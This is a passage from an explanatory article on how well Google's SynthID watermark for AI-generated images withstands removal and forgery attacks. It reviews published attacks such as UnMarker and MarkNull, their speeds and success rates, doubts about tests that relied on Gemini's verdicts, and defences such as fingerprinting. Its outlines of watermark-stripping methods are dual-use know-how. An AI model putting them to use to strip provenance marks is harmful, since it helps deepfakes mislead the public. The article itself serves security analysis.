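Google never expected SynthID to withstand every attack. Gowal and colleagues wrote in 2025 that "achieving perfect security is impossible" and that their main goal was to make black-box attacks "computationally infeasible at scale". Google could meet that goal even if an attack worked on individual images. If removing the watermark took an hour of expensive computing per picture, nobody could do it to millions of images, but someone could still do it to a single deepfake of a politician.

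The researchers classify attackers by their goals, access and computing power. Besides removing or forging the mark, an attacker might try to copy the networks, extract secret keys or change the hidden message. All of these attacks are much easier for someone who has both the marked and unmarked versions of a picture, because the difference between them is the watermark. Google keeps the unmarked versions of its own pictures private.

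Training the decoder against the most damaging change to each picture, rather than random edits, would also help, but Gowal and colleagues call this problem largely unsolved. They instead aimed to resist attackers with limited information and computing power.

The paper also reports that SynthID was robust in tests against "weak" regeneration models, such as variational autoencoders, which squeeze a picture into a compact code and rebuild it from that. It gives no figures for this and doesn't say how SynthID performs against diffusion models, which are stronger. The appendices cover ordinary edits at other image sizes but no regeneration attacks.

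### UnMarker

Kassis and Hengartner (2025) argue in *UnMarker* that an attacker can work out where a robust watermark must be, because a detector has to be able to find it whatever the picture shows. Individual pixel values vary too much between pictures to carry a reliable mark, so the watermark has to alter the strength of the picture's frequencies, meaning how much of it consists of gradual changes and how much of rapid ones. The UnMarker attack disturbs those strengths while keeping the picture close to the original. The attacker doesn't need the detector or any knowledge of the watermark.

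Kassis and Hengartner's main results are for seven published watermarks, the most resistant of which was detected only 43% of the time after the attack. Their introduction mentions SynthID as an example of a system in commercial testing. The SynthID figure spread through press coverage. A United Nations University article reports the fall from 100% to around 21% and quotes Kassis telling The Register that the attack was "extremely effective against this commercial system as well". The article omits the number of pictures tested and the false positive rate. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* says only that the method worked more than half the time on different systems, including SynthID.

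UNU is also wrong to describe any detection rate below 50% as no better than chance, because a coin toss would flag half of all unmarked photographs too. If a detector catches 21% of attacked pictures and wrongly flags only 0.1% of unmarked ones, a positive result is still strong evidence of a watermark. Someone who posted ten attacked pictures would have about a 90% chance of being caught at least once, if the results were independent, compared with 21% for someone who posted one.

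UnMarker is also slow. Kassis said it takes two minutes or less per picture on a high-end graphics processor, but the MarkNull paper later reported more than 700 seconds. At the slower speed, one processor could clean about 120 pictures a day. Google could reasonably say that this isn't an attack "at scale".

### MarkNull

*MARKNULL* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is much faster. It uses a free public image generator as a stand-in for the one that made the picture. It converts the picture into the generator's compact internal code and estimates the random noise the generator would have started from. It then adjusts the code to break its statistical link with that noise, while keeping the picture looking much the same.

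This is aimed most directly at marks such as Tree-Ring, which sit in the starting noise, whereas SynthID adds its mark to a finished picture. For marks like SynthID's, the researchers argue that the generator's compact code for a picture has room for natural image content but little for a hidden pattern, so most of the pattern disappears when the generator rebuilds the picture. That can't be the whole explanation, because an autoencoder also rebuilds a picture from a compact code, and in their own test this did nothing to SynthID.

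The researchers made 20 pictures with Google's Imagen 3 and ran nine attacks on them, including UnMarker and MarkNull-A, a faster version of their own attack. They then asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether the watermark was still there.

| Attack | Image quality score | SynthID marks removed |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder regeneration | 4.07 | None |
| MarkNull | 3.87 | All 20 |
| MarkNull-A | 3.70 | All 20 |
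| Diffusion regeneration | 3.66 | All 20 |
| NPA | 3.45 | All 20 |
| CtrlRegen+ | 3.29 | All 20 |
| Imprint | 3.21 | All 20 |
| UnMarker | 2.86 | All 20 |
| NFPA | 1.21 | All 20 |

The first row supports Google, because SynthID withstood the weakest attack, the same kind of regeneration that Gowal and colleagues said they had prepared for. But diffusion regeneration, a form of the attack that Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2023, removed every watermark. So attackers didn't need MarkNull to remove SynthID, although MarkNull damaged the pictures less.

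MarkNull's quality score of 3.87 out of 5 means that it did well compared with the other attacks, but its pictures could still look bad. The score adds up five standard measures, each rescaled so that the worst method in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1.

Cao and colleagues also give absolute figures for a gentler version of MarkNull, which also removed every mark. The altered images scored 0.80 out of 1 for structural similarity, and the typical pixel error works out to about 14 brightness levels out of 256. Most people could probably see some difference with the two versions side by side, but someone who had only the attacked copy might not notice anything wrong.

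If MarkNull's results hold up, its speed does the most harm to Google's position. MarkNull-A takes half a second per picture, so a single graphics processor could remove the watermark from more than 170,000 pictures a day. It needs no access to SynthID's encoder or detector, so Google's secrecy gives no protection against it.

The sample is small, though. An attack that worked 86% of the time would still succeed on all 20 pictures in about one test in 20. If Gemini's verdicts were right, the result is good evidence that these attacks usually work.

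Removing a watermark may also leave traces. Cao and colleagues found that attacked pictures tend to change more than untouched ones when a diffusion model rebuilds them. Their detector, which uses this difference, caught more than 90% of attacked pictures watermarked with SleeperMark, with few false alarms. It was less consistent against MarkNull-A, and it worked best on watermarks built into the generation process, unlike SynthID's.

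### Can Gemini's verdicts be trusted?

Google's detector wasn't open to the public when Cao and colleagues ran their test, so they had to rely on Gemini. Journalists had already tested Gemini in January 2026, when The Intercept (2026) asked it about a picture the White House had posted on X, in which the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong appeared to be crying. The reporters also uploaded a cropped and re-encoded copy and an earlier version in which she wasn't crying. Gemini gave inconsistent answers about whether Google's AI had been involved.

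Lead Stories (2026) had similar trouble with a video that Gemini first labeled as watermarked and, in later chats, as not watermarked. This led the fact-checkers to the fault described earlier, in which Gemini gave every file in a chat the same result as the first.

This fault could have affected the MarkNull test, where every attack scored either 0% or 100%. If the researchers checked all 20 pictures from one attack in a single chat before Google fixed the fault in July 2026, Gemini could have repeated its first answer 20 times, which would produce this pattern. Attacks that always work would produce it too. In describing the test, Cao and colleagues say only that they followed Google's procedure for checking images, using Gemini's fast mode.

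UnMarker's perfect score is another reason for doubt. In the same study, it barely affected most of the published watermarks, and the decoders for eight of them still read 92% of the bits correctly on average. Yet it apparently removed SynthID from all 20 pictures. At the 79% success rate implied by the earlier figure of 21% detection, that would happen less than 1% of the time. Google may have changed SynthID between the two tests, the researchers may have run the attack differently, or Gemini may have missed marks that were still there.

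The results table has no row for unattacked pictures, so it doesn't show how often Gemini misses the mark anyway. The autoencoder row partly makes up for this, because Gemini reported the mark in all 20 of those pictures and so wasn't answering "no" every time. If the chat fault did affect the test, with one chat per attack, each of the other eight attacks would still have removed the mark from its first picture. That would be a far smaller result, but it would be odd for eight different attacks to succeed on their first picture if SynthID were hard to remove.

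A better test is now possible because Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public on 7 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Researchers could repeat the MarkNull test using the detector instead of the chatbot, on a few hundred pictures, with unattacked ones for comparison.

Attackers can use the public detector as well. Kassis and Hengartner designed UnMarker to work without detector feedback because companies were restricting access to their detectors, and they considered watermarks with public detectors already vulnerable. Google bars bulk queries, according to Rijo, and Gowal and colleagues had suggested limiting queries as a defence. Such a limit should slow anyone using the detector to remove watermarks from thousands of pictures, but it does much less to stop someone with one picture, who may need only a few attempts.

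### Faking the mark

None of these tests involved putting SynthID's mark on a picture that Google's AI had not generated or edited. Gowal and colleagues describe two main defences against this kind of forgery.

The first is to tie the mark to the image's content. If SynthID stamped the same pattern on every image, an attacker could recover the pattern from one and add it to another. The encoder therefore adapts the mark to each image, and the researchers trained it to reduce the chance that a mark taken from one image will work on another. They give no figures for how often a transplanted mark still works.

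The second defence is to check the picture against stored records. Google could keep a fingerprint (a short numerical summary that stays similar after ordinary edits) of every image it generates. A forger would then have to fake the watermark on a picture that also matched a stored fingerprint. This would be a strong defence, because a real news photograph shouldn't match anything Google's models have made.

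But fingerprints cost money to store, and false matches become more common as the database grows, so Gowal and colleagues expect a company to keep them only for a limited time. Once Google had deleted a picture's fingerprint, the check could no longer tell a genuine watermark on that picture from a forged one. The researchers say they explored fingerprinting, but they don't say that a picture must match a stored fingerprint before Google's detector reports a watermark.

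In April 2026, a developer using the name Aloshdenny claimed to be able to remove SynthID's watermark from pictures and insert it into others. Google disputed this, according to AI Productivity's *Google Disputes Claim That Its SynthID AI Watermark Was Reverse-Engineered*. The Verge reported the claim and the denial without testing either, in an article copied in TechYes' *Google synthid ai watermarking system reverse engineered*. If the insertion claim were true, Google's attempt to tie each watermark to its picture would have failed. An independent test on photographs of known origin could settle the matter, but without one, both the claim and the denial are weak evidence.

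A real photograph can also have a genuine mark. On its SynthID page, as quoted by The Intercept, Google invites people to check whether an image "was generated, or edited, by Google AI". A photograph of a real event could therefore test positive because someone used Google's AI to tidy up the background. Neither defence would help, since the mark is authentic and the edited picture did come from Google's system. A "detected" result shows that Google's AI was involved, so people who read it as "fake" can be misled even if nobody forged the watermark.

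### What now depends on SynthID

Far more depends on the watermark now than in 2023, when a limited number of Google's cloud customers could try it. By October 2025, Google had used it on over ten billion images and video frames, according to Gowal and colleagues. In spring 2026, Google announced that people had used its tools to create more than 100 billion AI images and videos, according to Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026). The two figures count different things, so they don't show a tenfold rise. But Gowal and colleagues write that Google watermarks all of its AI-generated imagery, so most of the 100 billion probably have the mark.

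A successful attack would be hard to undo, because Google can update its decoder but can't change the marks on pictures that people have already downloaded and shared. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that some weaknesses can be fixed only in the encoder, and that later versions may inherit them. If somebody learned to forge the current watermark, Google could issue a better one but would still have to recognise the old one on billions of existing pictures.

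Other companies now depend on SynthID too. OpenAI adopted it in May 2026 and uses it alongside signed metadata that follows the C2PA industry standard, according to The Next Web. Google's public detector covered content from four companies when it launched in October, and Romero (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that Apple's models would follow "soon".

Wider adoption makes the detector more useful, because a negative result rules out more possible sources. It also gives attackers more to gain, since a method that defeats SynthID may work on several companies' pictures at once. Gowal and colleagues warned that when watermarking is offered as a service, outside companies can end up holding both marked and unmarked versions of the same pictures, which are the pairs an attacker would most want.

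In August 2026, Google began letting users remove the visible watermark from their AI content, while the invisible one stays, according to *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* (Bonk, 2026). Without the visible label, viewers have to suspect a picture before they check it for the invisible mark, which someone may have removed.
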